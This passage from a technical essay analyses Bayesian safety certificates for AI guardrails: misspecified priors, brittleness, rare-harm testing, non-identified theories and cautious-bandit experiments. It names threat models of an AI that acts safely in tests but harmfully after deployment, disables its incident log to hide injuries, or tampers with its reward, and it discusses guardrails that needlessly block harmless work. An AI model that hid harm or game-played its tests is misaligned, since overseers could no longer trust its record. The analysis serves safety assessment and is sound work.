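Part of the proof extends to such theories. Suppose each theory predicts only the sensor readings, given everything else the system observes, and assigns no probabilities to the weather or to customers' orders. The posterior update then depends only on how well each theory predicts those readings. In the supermartingale argument, p(z) becomes the true probability of the next reading given the other observations, and it cancels as before. If a theory gives the true probabilities of the sensor readings, its posterior is therefore unlikely to fall far below its prior,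 whatever else the theory leaves out.

Somebody still has to decide which factors matter for harm. In the example, both theories covered only the valve, and the mistake was leaving out the pipe. But an auditor can ask the plant's engineers what all the possible causes of a leak are, which is a much narrower question than whether a model of the world is complete.

Infra-Bayesian theories, which can limit a probability without fixing it, are even easier to get right. A theory that puts warnings on 5 to 20 per cent of days and the risk of a leak at no more than 0.06 is true in the example, although it doesn't mention the pipe. Sensor readings can count against the claim about warnings, but they cannot test the claim about the leak, because nobody has opened the valve. A rival theory with the same range of warnings and a limit of 0.001 on the risk would fit the data equally well. Only outside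 knowledge, such as the plant's design or experience with similar valves, can justify one limit over the other. The circularity objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because the certificate needs a true premise that connects the observations to harm, and the posterior cannot supply it.

### Why full support is not enough

When a prior covers a continuous range of theories, each exact theory can have a prior probability of zero even when no theory has been left out. A natural substitute for realizability is full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every possible theory, however small, has a prior probability above zero. Full support is enough if the observations can take only finitely many values. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* recalls David Freedman's result that in this case the posterior is consistent, meaning that it concentrates on the truth as data accumulate,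 exactly when the truth lies in the prior's support.

When the data can take infinitely many values, a prior with full support can still give an inconsistent posterior. Freedman published a simple counterexample in 1963, and in 1965 he proved that the combinations of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent are exceptional in a topological sense. Doob's theorem still holds, but *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) points out that the set of theories it doesn't cover can become very large in problems of this kind.

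Diaconis and Freedman gave the best-known examples of Bayesian inconsistency in 1986. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, worries that people who know only the outline of these examples will think that nothing goes wrong outside contrived cases. His own example is elementary, and he once found the mistake it illustrates in work he was reviewing.

In this example, an analyst wants to estimate an unknown continuous distribution, such as that of pressure readings, and starts from a guess. A Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, treats the guess as worth some number of imaginary observations. If that number is fixed, real observations eventually outweigh the guess. But an analyst who is unsure how far to trust the guess may give the number its own prior and infer it from the data.

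The data then push the number up for the wrong reason. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process put all their probability on separate points, so the prior implies that some readings will repeat exactly. Continuous readings never do. Repeats should be rarer when the number of imaginary observations is larger, so their absence is evidence for a larger number. If the number has an exponential prior with a mean of 1, the ratio r of imaginary to real observations tends to the solution of

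1/r − ln(1 + 1/r) = 1

which is about 0.47. The guess then keeps a weight of r / (1 + r), or about 32 per cent, however much data arrives. Under a half-Cauchy prior, which gives more weight to very large numbers, the posterior converges to the guess itself. Under a half-normal prior, which gives them very little, it converges to the truth.

Suppose the chance of a dangerous pressure is 0.0001 under the guess but is actually 0.01. The estimate tends to about 0.0069 with the exponential prior, 0.0001 with the half-Cauchy and 0.01 with the half-normal. All three priors have full support as long as the guess does.

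Lorraine Schwartz found a condition in 1965 that prevents such failures. For every ε above zero, the prior must give positive weight to the theories whose KL divergence from the truth is less than ε. On average, the log-likelihood of these theories falls behind that of the truth by less than ε nats per observation. Theories with noticeably different predictions fall behind faster, so if ε is small enough, the nearby theories eventually outweigh them. Linero's priors do not meet the condition, because a distribution on separate points gives continuous data a probability of zero, which makes its divergence from the truth infinite.

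Schwartz's theorem guarantees convergence only in a weak sense, roughly that averages of smooth functions of the data approach their true values. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) reports only one known example that meets Schwartz's condition but fails to converge by a stricter measure, the Hellinger distance, and describes it as clearly contrived. A more serious difficulty for a certificate is that the condition depends on the unknown truth. An assessor can show that a smooth prior meets it for every accident rate between 0 and 1, but must still argue that the world has a single accident rate.

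### Bayesian brittleness

KL divergence is a demanding measure of closeness, since a theory that rules out something that can happen is infinitely far from the truth. But a model that is close to the truth in a less demanding sense can still give badly wrong answers. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan show this for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose the model and prior may change by some small total variation distance. If the measurements are precise enough, then for any data, some permitted change moves the posterior estimate of a quantity to the bottom of its range in the original model or below, and another moves it to the top or above.

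Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, illustrate the mechanism with four data points between 0.15 and 0.40. The unknown quantity θ lies between 0 and 1 and is the mean of the distribution that produced the data. With a uniform prior, its posterior mean is 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. They then set the probability to zero in a small interval around each data point, in the distribution for every θ below 0.99. If the intervals are narrow enough, this barely changes the distributions in total variation. But the data are now impossible for every θ below 0.99, so the posterior mean jumps above 0.99. The chance of four values no higher than 0.40 is only about 10⁻³⁸ when θ is 0.99, but all lower values of θ have been ruled out. Making the same change for high values of θ instead moves the posterior mean towards zero.

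Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the data that appeared, whereas total variation depends on all the data that might have. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) keeps the likelihood of the observed data fixed and varies the prior. If two priors are a total variation distance d apart, their posteriors are at most 2d / Z apart, where Z is the average probability of the data under one of the priors. With even odds on theories A and B from the running example, Z is about 0.51 after 300 harmless actions, so shifting 0.01 of the prior probability shifts at most 0.04 of the posterior probability.

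As the data become more numerous or more detailed, Z shrinks and the protection weakens. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove that sensitivity to the prior in general increases as this happens. That seems to contradict the idea that data outweigh the prior. Sprungk explains that a tiny change to a continuous prior can remove all the weight from a small region around the truth, so the posterior settles elsewhere. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan describe the reverse case, in which the prior puts no weight near the truth, and moving a tiny fraction of its weight there makes the posterior converge correctly. In the valve example, moving 0.001 of the prior to the cracked pipe was enough.

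Allowing for slight errors in the model does not solve the problem. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) examines priors that assume a model's errors are very small. When the model is wrong, mixing in any amount of a broader prior over errors can make the posterior converge to the broader prior's answer.

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the brittleness theorem but think it matters little in practice, because nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data or believe in them afterwards. Evans, reviewing a companion paper, adds that real measurements have limited range and precision, so the data can take only finitely many values. He also suspects that the class of priors is too large, since a large enough class makes any conclusion look brittle.

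Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan answer that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the first objection would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis. They also examine the effect of limiting how far the theories can disagree about the probability of the data. In one example, the upper bound on a probability is 0.5 before any data arrive. If each theory's probability for the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2, the bound rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. With a factor of 1 it stays at 0.5, but every theory then gives the data the same probability, so nobody can learn from the data. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered the brittleness results and Freedman's 1965 theorem unanswered challenges.

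For safety certificates, Evans's point about finite data is most convincing when the record is simple. An accident log has two possible entries per action. A video frame also has finitely many possible values, but too many for that to help. Wallstrom and Higdon's argument works best if people choose the theories before they see the data. But Scientist AI would generate theories to explain observations it already has, and a learned model may contain quirks no engineer would write in by hand. A prior based on description length gives some protection, because specifying a notch at each of a thousand data points takes many bits.

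### What each view can still guarantee

Of the five views, credal sets work best when no theory under consideration is exactly true, provided they take the form of partial theories. The harm bound then holds if the constraint on harm is true, no matter how everything the theory leaves open turns out. The developer has to defend that constraint with evidence from outside the record.

Robust Bayesian analysis still works in a narrower form. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) allows for every harm rate above its floor, so it doesn't depend on listing the right one. But it assumes that the rate stays constant and, in its basic form, that the actions are independent. For theories of the whole world, varying the priors on the listed theories doesn't account for an unlisted one, and including all models within a small total variation distance leads to brittleness.

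A universal prior still predicts observations well if some program closely approximates the truth, but its predictions about a kind of harm that has never been observed may be wrong. The harm bound for Bengio and colleagues' cautious set, weakened by η, holds only if a theory under consideration is nearly right about both the observations and the harm.

A single declared prior has no such theorem, but its review process can expose a missing theory. Model checks can show that the data are surprising under every listed theory, as the 45 warnings were. If the cracked pipe had produced warnings at the same rate as a sound valve, these checks would not have flagged the data, and somebody would have had to think of the pipe without their help.

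## Whether evidence outweighs the prior when harm is rare

Even if the true theory is on the list, its prior may be far too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes priors as "washing out" when enough data brings people with different priors to the same conclusion, provided nobody gives the true hypothesis a prior too close to zero. The entry adds that priors matter most while the evidence separating the hypotheses is weak. A record without harm is weak evidence about rare harm, so the prior still matters in that case.

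### When different priors come to agree

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of data. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, their predictions of the rest of the stream converge if neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes, and it covers only what appears in the stream.

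The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies when a fixed number of quantities are unknown, such as a single harm rate. After n independent observations, the posterior is close to a bell curve centred near the best estimate from the data alone. Its width shrinks as 1/√n and depends on the Fisher information, so a confident assessor and a sceptic end up with nearly the same curve. This requires that the statistical model is correct, that different values of the unknown predict different data, that the true value lies away from the edge of its possible range, and that the prior density is positive and finite around it. With infinitely many unknowns, convergence can fail altogether, as Linero's example showed.

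*The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2012) covers the case where the true harm rate is zero, at the edge of the possible range. The posterior still converges to the truth, and its width shrinks faster than usual, in proportion to 1/n. But it is no longer a bell curve, and its shape depends on the prior however large n becomes. If the prior density near a rate of x = 0 is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹, the shape depends on the exponent a, which the statistician can choose freely. In one of the paper's examples, where the count of events is always zero, reducing a from 0.5 to 0.05 shortens the 95 per cent interval for the rate from 1.92/n to 0.27/n, a sevenfold difference at every n. A small enough a makes the interval arbitrarily short after a single observation.

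### Ten thousand actions without a failure

When harm is rare, the record before the first failure looks the same as it would if the harm rate were zero. Suppose three assessors start with the priors Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 1) and Beta(0.01, 1), and the system then completes 10,000 harmless actions. After n harmless actions, a Beta(a, 1) prior gives an expected harm rate of a / (n + a + 1), so the assessors' estimates are about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

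| Prior | Initial probability that the rate is below one in a million | Expected rate after 10,000 harmless actions | Expected rate if one of the 10,000 did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.000001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 1) | 0.001 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.87 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

The same record leads to estimates a hundredfold apart, and more harmless actions lower all three without changing that ratio. At a guardrail threshold of 0.001, the gap makes no difference because all three assessors allow the next action. If the threshold were one in a million, the assessor with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), would need about a million harmless actions before signing. The assessor with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior could sign now, but was already 87 per cent sure before the test that the rate was below one in a million.

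A single harmful action brings the estimates from the different priors within a factor of two of each other. After 100 harmful actions, they would differ by about 1 per cent. Agreement therefore depends on the number of failures, and a long record with no failures contributes little. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds for any harm rate strictly between 0 and 1, but the choice of prior stops mattering much only after the system has done harm many times. If harm means a fatal accident or worse, nobody can responsibly collect those data.

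### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, for which a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with a flat prior on the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

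t / (t + s)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

A stronger prior can make up for limited test evidence, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who wants a probability of 0.5 that a system will run for a million hours, after a test of only 1,000 hours. With one prior that gives this result, the probability was already 0.458 before the test, so the test raised it by 0.042. With another, the test raised it by 0.001, from 0.499.

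In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion without using priors. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for one failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. That is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units, and they thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten units.

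Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough either. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that receives few inputs in service but can process test inputs quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a month needs 16 days of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second. An AI system that makes a few large decisions a year might also be a favourable case if someone could simulate each decision and judge the outcome almost instantly. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually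 take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers takes time too.

Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that confidence then depends on the trustworthiness of the simulator and of the procedure that judges the test results. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had read into their earlier paper. The strength of the claim that testing can support depends on the system and the other evidence available. In conservative Bayesian inference, for example, the mileage required for a self-driving car ranged from 69 million to 476 million, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. The international standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse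 of Statistics* notes that the standard recognises such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in such claims if they rewrote the earlier paper. They also see advantages, in some cases, to assessing the probability that software is perfect, meaning it has no faults. Careful design and proof are evidence of perfection, but it is hard to infer from them how often faulty software would fail. Allowing for perfection can make a clean record much stronger evidence of safety. Suppose an assessor gives perfection a probability of one half and otherwise has a uniform prior on the harm rate. After 10,000 harmless actions, the expected rate is about one in 100 million, compared with one in 10,000 without the chance of perfection. The rate falls this far because, under the uniform prior, a faulty system would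 probably have done harm by then. If a faulty system would instead do harm once in 100,000 actions, the same record is only weak evidence of perfection, and the expected rate is nearly 500 times higher than with the uniform prior.

### Theories that predict the same record

In all these cases, a long enough test would outweigh the prior. No test can do so if two theories give the same probability to everything in the record. Bengio and colleagues compare two such theories, one of actual harm and one of recorded harm. As long as recording works, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds.

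Suppose the AI system proposes an action that would disable the incident log and has a 0.01 chance of injuring someone. The risk is 0.01 under the theory of actual harm and zero under the theory of recorded harm, since the log would not record the injury. If the theory of actual harm has a prior of 0.2, the averaged risk is 0.002 and the guardrail blocks the action. If the prior is 0.05, the averaged risk is 0.0005 and the guardrail allows it. A century of accurate records would change neither figure. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that two assessors will come to agree about what the log will show, so they may disagree permanently about whether anyone will get hurt.

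The same ambiguity affects systems that learn from rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

Designers can try to separate such theories through the prior. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent confined to a room with its operator, whose prior penalises theories for the memory they use. A theory in which rewards depend on the outside world should need more memory, because it has to model more than the room. A large enough penalty should therefore eliminate theories that give the agent a reason to interfere outside. The paper presents this as an intuitive claim about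 sufficiently accurate theories. If the claim is wrong, the penalty may favour the wrong theory.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identified if different values of it predict the same data. If the actual harm rate is h and the log catches a fraction s of harmful events, the data identify only the recorded rate, h × s. If the recorded rate is 0.0002, the actual rate is 0.0002 if the log is complete and 0.002 if it catches one harmful event in ten. *Inference and decision for set identified parameters* divides prior knowledge into a revisable part, which data can update, and an unrevisable part, which data cannot. Here the log can update the assessor's beliefs about the recorded rate, but not beliefs about s given that rate.

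Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep a single prior for what the data can revise, allow a class of priors for the rest, and report the range of posterior answers. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) likewise puts a prior only on what the data can identify and derives the set of answers compatible with it. If the assessor can show that the log records at least a quarter of harmful events, the actual rate in the example lies between 0.0002 and 0.0008, which is low enough for the guardrail. A longer record of the same kind would estimate the recorded rate more precisely but would not narrow the fourfold range. This approach is robust Bayesian analysis applied only to the part of the prior that data cannot revise, and it is much more informative than varying the whole prior.

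*The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that data can still change beliefs about a non-identified quantity indirectly. In the running example, where theories A and B have harm rates of 0.0001 and 0.01, suppose the assessor also assigns a 0.1 probability that the log is dead and records nothing. After 300 actions with no recorded harm, that probability rises to 0.18, because a dead log always produces a clean record. With even prior odds on A and B, the averaged risk is then 0.0014, compared with 0.0006 if the log were known to work, so the guardrail blocks the next action. A longer clean record cannot reverse this, because the averaged risk never falls below about 0.00106.

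### A system that changes after deployment

A test record has the same weakness if the system can tell tests from real use. Suppose a steady system has a harm rate of 0.0001 everywhere, while a switching system has the same rate in tests but a rate of 0.5 once deployed. Any test result is as probable for one system as for the other, so the probability of the switching system stays at its prior however many tests are passed. With a prior of 0.01 on the switching system, the averaged risk of the first real action is about 0.005, and the guardrail blocks it. With a prior of 0.001, the risk is about 0.0006, and the guardrail allows it.

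Littlewood and Strigini required test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and in 1993 they knew of no way to apply results from one environment to another. Testers of ordinary software can try to meet this condition by sampling realistic inputs, but realistic inputs are not enough if the system can detect any remaining difference from real use. Deployment would soon separate the two theories, since each harmless action roughly halves the odds that the system switches, but a switching system has an even chance of doing harm with its first action.

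### Evidence that could separate such theories

Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if it is more probable under one than the other. Running longer tests, testing more copies of the system, or having more people read the same log does not provide such evidence.

Mechanistic evidence, which comes from examining the system's internal workings, could meet it. A switching system has to respond to some difference between tests and real use, and its response may leave a trace inside the network. Suppose an inspection finds this trace in 80 per cent of switching systems and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of steady ones. If the inspection finds no trace, the odds that the system switches fall by a factor of 4.5. With a prior of 0.01, the averaged risk then falls from 0.005 to 0.0012, which is still slightly too high.

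The inspection's detection rate is itself an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that separate evidence can support such auxiliary assumptions. Researchers could deliberately build switching systems and count how many the inspection catches. This count would overstate the detection rate if deliberately built switches were easier to find than those that arise in training. Repeating an inspection also adds little if it misses the same kinds of switches every time.

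Adversarial evidence comes from people who try to provoke the harmful behaviour, for example by making a test look like deployment. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling a switching system, and a fooled system does harm half the time. Each harmless result then lowers the odds that the system is a switching one by 5 per cent, and 45 of them lower the odds tenfold. But if one in ten switching systems is fooled by every test and the rest are never fooled, no number of tests can lower the odds by more than 10 per cent. Testers also cannot reproduce some triggers, such as a degree of real power that nobody would grant during a test.

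The same approach works for the incident log. Auditors can stage accidents and count how many the log records, or give the system a chance to alter the log while a hidden copy keeps recording. The probability of each result depends on whether the log is reliable, so these tests provide evidence about its reliability that ordinary operation cannot.

Structural evidence concerns how the system and its surroundings are built. A second source of records that the AI cannot reach, such as hospital admissions, would show a discrepancy if the log were missing injuries. A simple, separate monitor of the kind Zhao and colleagues recommend for cars makes it matter less which theory is true, though it does not reveal which one is. If the monitor stops 99 per cent of harmful actions, the risk from a switching system falls from 0.5 to 0.005. With a prior of 0.01 on switching, the averaged risk is then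 about 0.00005.

That calculation assumes the monitor is as effective against a switching system as against ordinary faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. An AI system that searched for the monitor's blind spots would make joint failures far more common.

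A developer's record with earlier systems is also relevant, because those systems have had the chance to switch in real use. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which starts from ignorance, gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n successes in n attempts. After ten good systems out of ten, the chance that the next will be bad is therefore one in twelve, and even that figure assumes the new system resembles the old ones.

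A theory may agree with the true one about the records, the network's internals and every test anyone can stage, and differ only about what the next action will do. None of this evidence can count against such a theory, so only a low prior can keep its posterior probability low.

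## How much useful action a cautious bound allows

A developer can guard against theories that no evidence excludes by keeping them all in the cautious set, but the guardrail may then block every action. Adding a theory never lowers the highest harm probability in the set and may raise it, so the list of permitted actions stays the same or gets shorter. The same is true of adding priors to a robust analysis or distributions to a credal set. In the running example, adding theory B to a set that contains only theory A raises the harm bound from 0.0001 to 0.01, and adding a program that lists the record and then predicts disaster raises it to 1. Raising the guardrail's threshold would permit some of the blocked actions again, but it would also permit actions whose true risk is as high as the new threshold allows.

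### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, which are on or off at random and visible to the agent. A hidden list, also random, determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of its rewarded features that are on, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's theories are the 1,024 possible lists. It starts with equal weight on each, updates the weights after every pull, and picks arms at random with a preference for high expected rewards.

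If any single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4. Pulling an arm with four features that raise the reward causes an explosion about half the time. With three such features, it happens about one time in seven, and with two, about one time in fifty. High rewards are dangerous by design, to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

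The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds, and tried the cautious set with different values of α.

| Guardrail | Risk it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Risk under the actual hidden list, which no real guardrail could know | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average | Risk averaged over the posterior | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
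| Largest product | Risk under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability | About as conservative as the cautious set with a small α |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Highest risk in a very small set | Few rejections and frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |
| Cautious set, middling α | Highest risk in a medium-sized set | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
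| Cautious set, α near 0 | Highest risk in a large set | Almost every arm rejected, few explosions and little reward, even at looser thresholds |

Even using the true theory does not prevent explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each pull separately. A risk of 0.1 per pull gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion over 25 pulls. Arms with two features that give reward are well below the threshold, at about 0.02 per pull, but their risk over 25 pulls is still about 40 per cent. With α near 1, early explosions at this threshold become so common that the extra reward starts to disappear.

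A small α restricts the agent from the first pull. The theorem's guarantee applies here only if α is below 1/1,024, and any α that small keeps all 1,024 theories while their weights are equal. The cautious guardrail therefore judges each arm by the worst theory for it, in which every feature the arm has on adds to its reward. At a threshold of 0.1, this guardrail rejects every arm with three or more features on. In about 57 per cent of episodes it rejects all ten arms, and the episode ends before the agent has done anything. The average guardrail rejects only arms with five or more features on, and ends fewer than 1 per cent of episodes at this stage. If the cautious guardrail allows an arm, the agent learns about at most two features from pulling it, and never gets most of the evidence that could clear the other arms.

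A separate test measured how often the harm bound was at least as high as the true risk when an agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. With values of α above 1/1,024, the bound still held far more often than the theorem required, but mainly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. A developer who reported only how often the bound held overall would miss these underestimates.

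The simulation is good evidence about how α affects caution, because the posterior is exact and the researchers know the true risk of every arm. But the computer draws the hidden list from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considers, and both the draw and the agent's prior treat every list as equally likely. The true theory is therefore always among those the agent considers, so the simulation cannot test the objection in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*. It also does not help anyone choose α when the prior of the true theory is unknown.

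The prior matches the computer's random draw, which also favours averaging. Because of this match, about one in ten pulls with an averaged risk of 0.1 will explode, but this may not hold with a badly chosen prior. The experiment therefore does not show that averaging is as safe as a cautious set with a middling α.

Results from working software are less extreme. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents that learns from records of abnormal behaviour. Three reviewers classified 300 runs. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 of them, and in 100 of those the agent still finished all its harmless work. The guardrail introduced abnormal behaviour in seven runs. In 55 runs the agent left harmless work undone, often because it gave up after a block when it could safely have continued with something else. These counts suggest that how much harmless work an agent completes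 under a guardrail depends partly on how it responds to a block, but they don't bound the risk of harms that didn't occur in the 300 runs.

### When new evidence widens the range

More evidence doesn't always make a cautious bound less restrictive. With credal sets, an observation can widen the range of probabilities whatever its result, an effect called dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

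Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, give an example that goes back to Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. It might always match the first, always differ from it, or anything in between. Each toss has a probability of exactly 0.5 of landing heads, but the probability that both do can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the second toss lands heads, then

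P(first heads | second heads) = P(both heads) / 0.5

which can be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the second toss lands tails. A precise estimate becomes completely vague, and anyone could have predicted this before the second toss.

Access to more information can make a guardrail block an action it would otherwise allow. Suppose an action has a known risk of 0.0008 and the guardrail's threshold is 0.001, so it allows the action. Now suppose the guardrail also has access to a warning light that is red half the time, but nobody knows how the light relates to the risk. When the light is red, the risk could be as high as 0.0016, because all the harm might occur when it is red. The same reasoning applies when the light is green, so the guardrail blocks the action whichever color the light is.

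Critics see this as a defect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that it conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* also discusses Roger White's objection that if you know your range will be 0 to 1 tomorrow whatever you learn, you should arguably have that range today. The entry replies that each distribution in the set respects this principle. The sets after heads and after tails also differ, though they give the same range for the first toss.

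The defenders have the stronger argument, because the vagueness comes from a real gap in what people know. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that dilation cannot happen if the two events are known to be independent. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe two patients who will receive different treatments, assigned by a coin toss. Before the toss, each patient has a 0.5 chance of improving more than the other. Afterwards, the chance could be anything, since nobody knows which treatment is better. The 0.5 came from the fairness of the coin and reflected no knowledge of the treatments.

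An honest range can still lead to needless refusals. The risk cannot be at its worst for both colours of the warning light, because if it is 0.0016 when the light is red, it must be zero when the light is green. A policy of always acting therefore has a risk of exactly 0.0008. A certificate for the whole policy can use that figure, but a guardrail that checks each action after the colour is known has to use 0.0016. An operator who relies on the policy's certificate accepts that all the risk may fall under one colour.

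Waiting for more data does not always help, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists in the long run in certain robust Bayesian models. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores other updating rules that can shrink the range. But Gong and Meng show that, of two well-known alternatives to the generalized Bayes rule, one can widen a range that the other narrows. Each rule fills the gap in the model with its own assumptions. For a safety certificate, it is better to investigate how the light relates to the risk. If engineers can show that neither colour raises the risk by more than a fifth, the upper probability is 0.00096 and the action passes.

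### Mentors

A mentor can supply evidence that a cautious agent would never collect alone. Suppose a bandit arm has five features on, two of which give reward. With α at 0.00005, the guardrail rejects the arm at first. If a mentor pulls it nine times and the rewards average 2, every theory in which three or more of those features give reward drops out of the cautious set. The bound falls to about 0.02, and the guardrail allows the arm. However, there is about a one in six chance that one of the mentor's nine pulls causes an explosion.

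*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proves that its agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent asks for help tends to zero. The mentor only has to act safely, which is easier than supervising because a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have chosen.

These results assume that the true theories of the world and of the mentor both have priors above zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without some restriction of this kind, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also proves that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can learn to avoid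 catastrophe by asking for help at a rate that tends to zero.

The Golden Handcuffs agent has a similar guarantee, but it also avoids harmless novelty. If a useful result requires performing better than any mentor can, achieving it would be unprecedented, so the agent is barred from it too. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors and formally verifying their safety. That would allow more useful action, but the mentors would then need a safety certificate.

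Ebtekar and Cohen's performance guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more cautious. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor grows with the square of L, the size of the imagined penalty. With L at 2⁵⁰, a single mentor and a true theory of 1,000 bits, the bound does not rule out any shortfall, however large, until roughly 10¹⁰⁰ steps have passed. The agent might do well much sooner, and Ebtekar and Cohen say only experiments can show whether the trade-off between caution and performance is acceptable.

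### Fallback policies

A fallback policy gives the system something safe to do when the guardrail refuses. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm too far above those of abstaining, and a refusal can trigger a fallback. Comparing an action with abstention matters when doing nothing is dangerous. If stopping a car on a motorway has a risk of 0.002 and driving on has a risk of 0.0015, a fixed threshold of 0.001 blocks driving on, even though it is safer than stopping. Pulling over at the next exit might be a better fallback, but somebody has to verify that it is safe in all the conditions where the car might need it.

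*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a safe baseline action is always available, and calculates how heavily to penalize the other actions. An overseer gives each action a warning score, and the system subtracts λ times that score from the action's apparent usefulness. Suppose no harmful action looks more than 10 units more useful than the baseline. If every harmful action has a warning score of at least 2, a λ of 5 is enough to rule them out, and a harmless action that scores 0.1 loses only half a unit. If harmful actions may score as little as 0.2, λ has to be 50. The harmless action then loses 5 units, and the system rejects it unless it looks at least 5 units more useful than the baseline. Better detection of harm therefore allows more useful action at the same level of safety.

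### Narrower domains and smaller sets

Restricting the system to a narrower task can also reduce how much useful action a cautious bound blocks, because fewer theories are then relevant to whether an action is harmful. For example, a system that only screens DNA orders doesn't need a theory of motorway traffic. The developer still gives up useful action, but does so openly, by excluding tasks from the system's job.

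For a given task, evidence from outside the record can justify considering fewer theories. Suppose the bandit's engineers could show that at most two of the ten features ever pay. Only 56 of the 1,024 hidden lists would remain, and no arm could have a risk above about 0.02, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow all ten arms from the start. If the engineers were wrong, it would still allow all ten, including any that explode half the time. In the actual simulation, the hidden list is one of those 56 in only about one episode in 18.

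## Whether a trained network has the prior its certificate names

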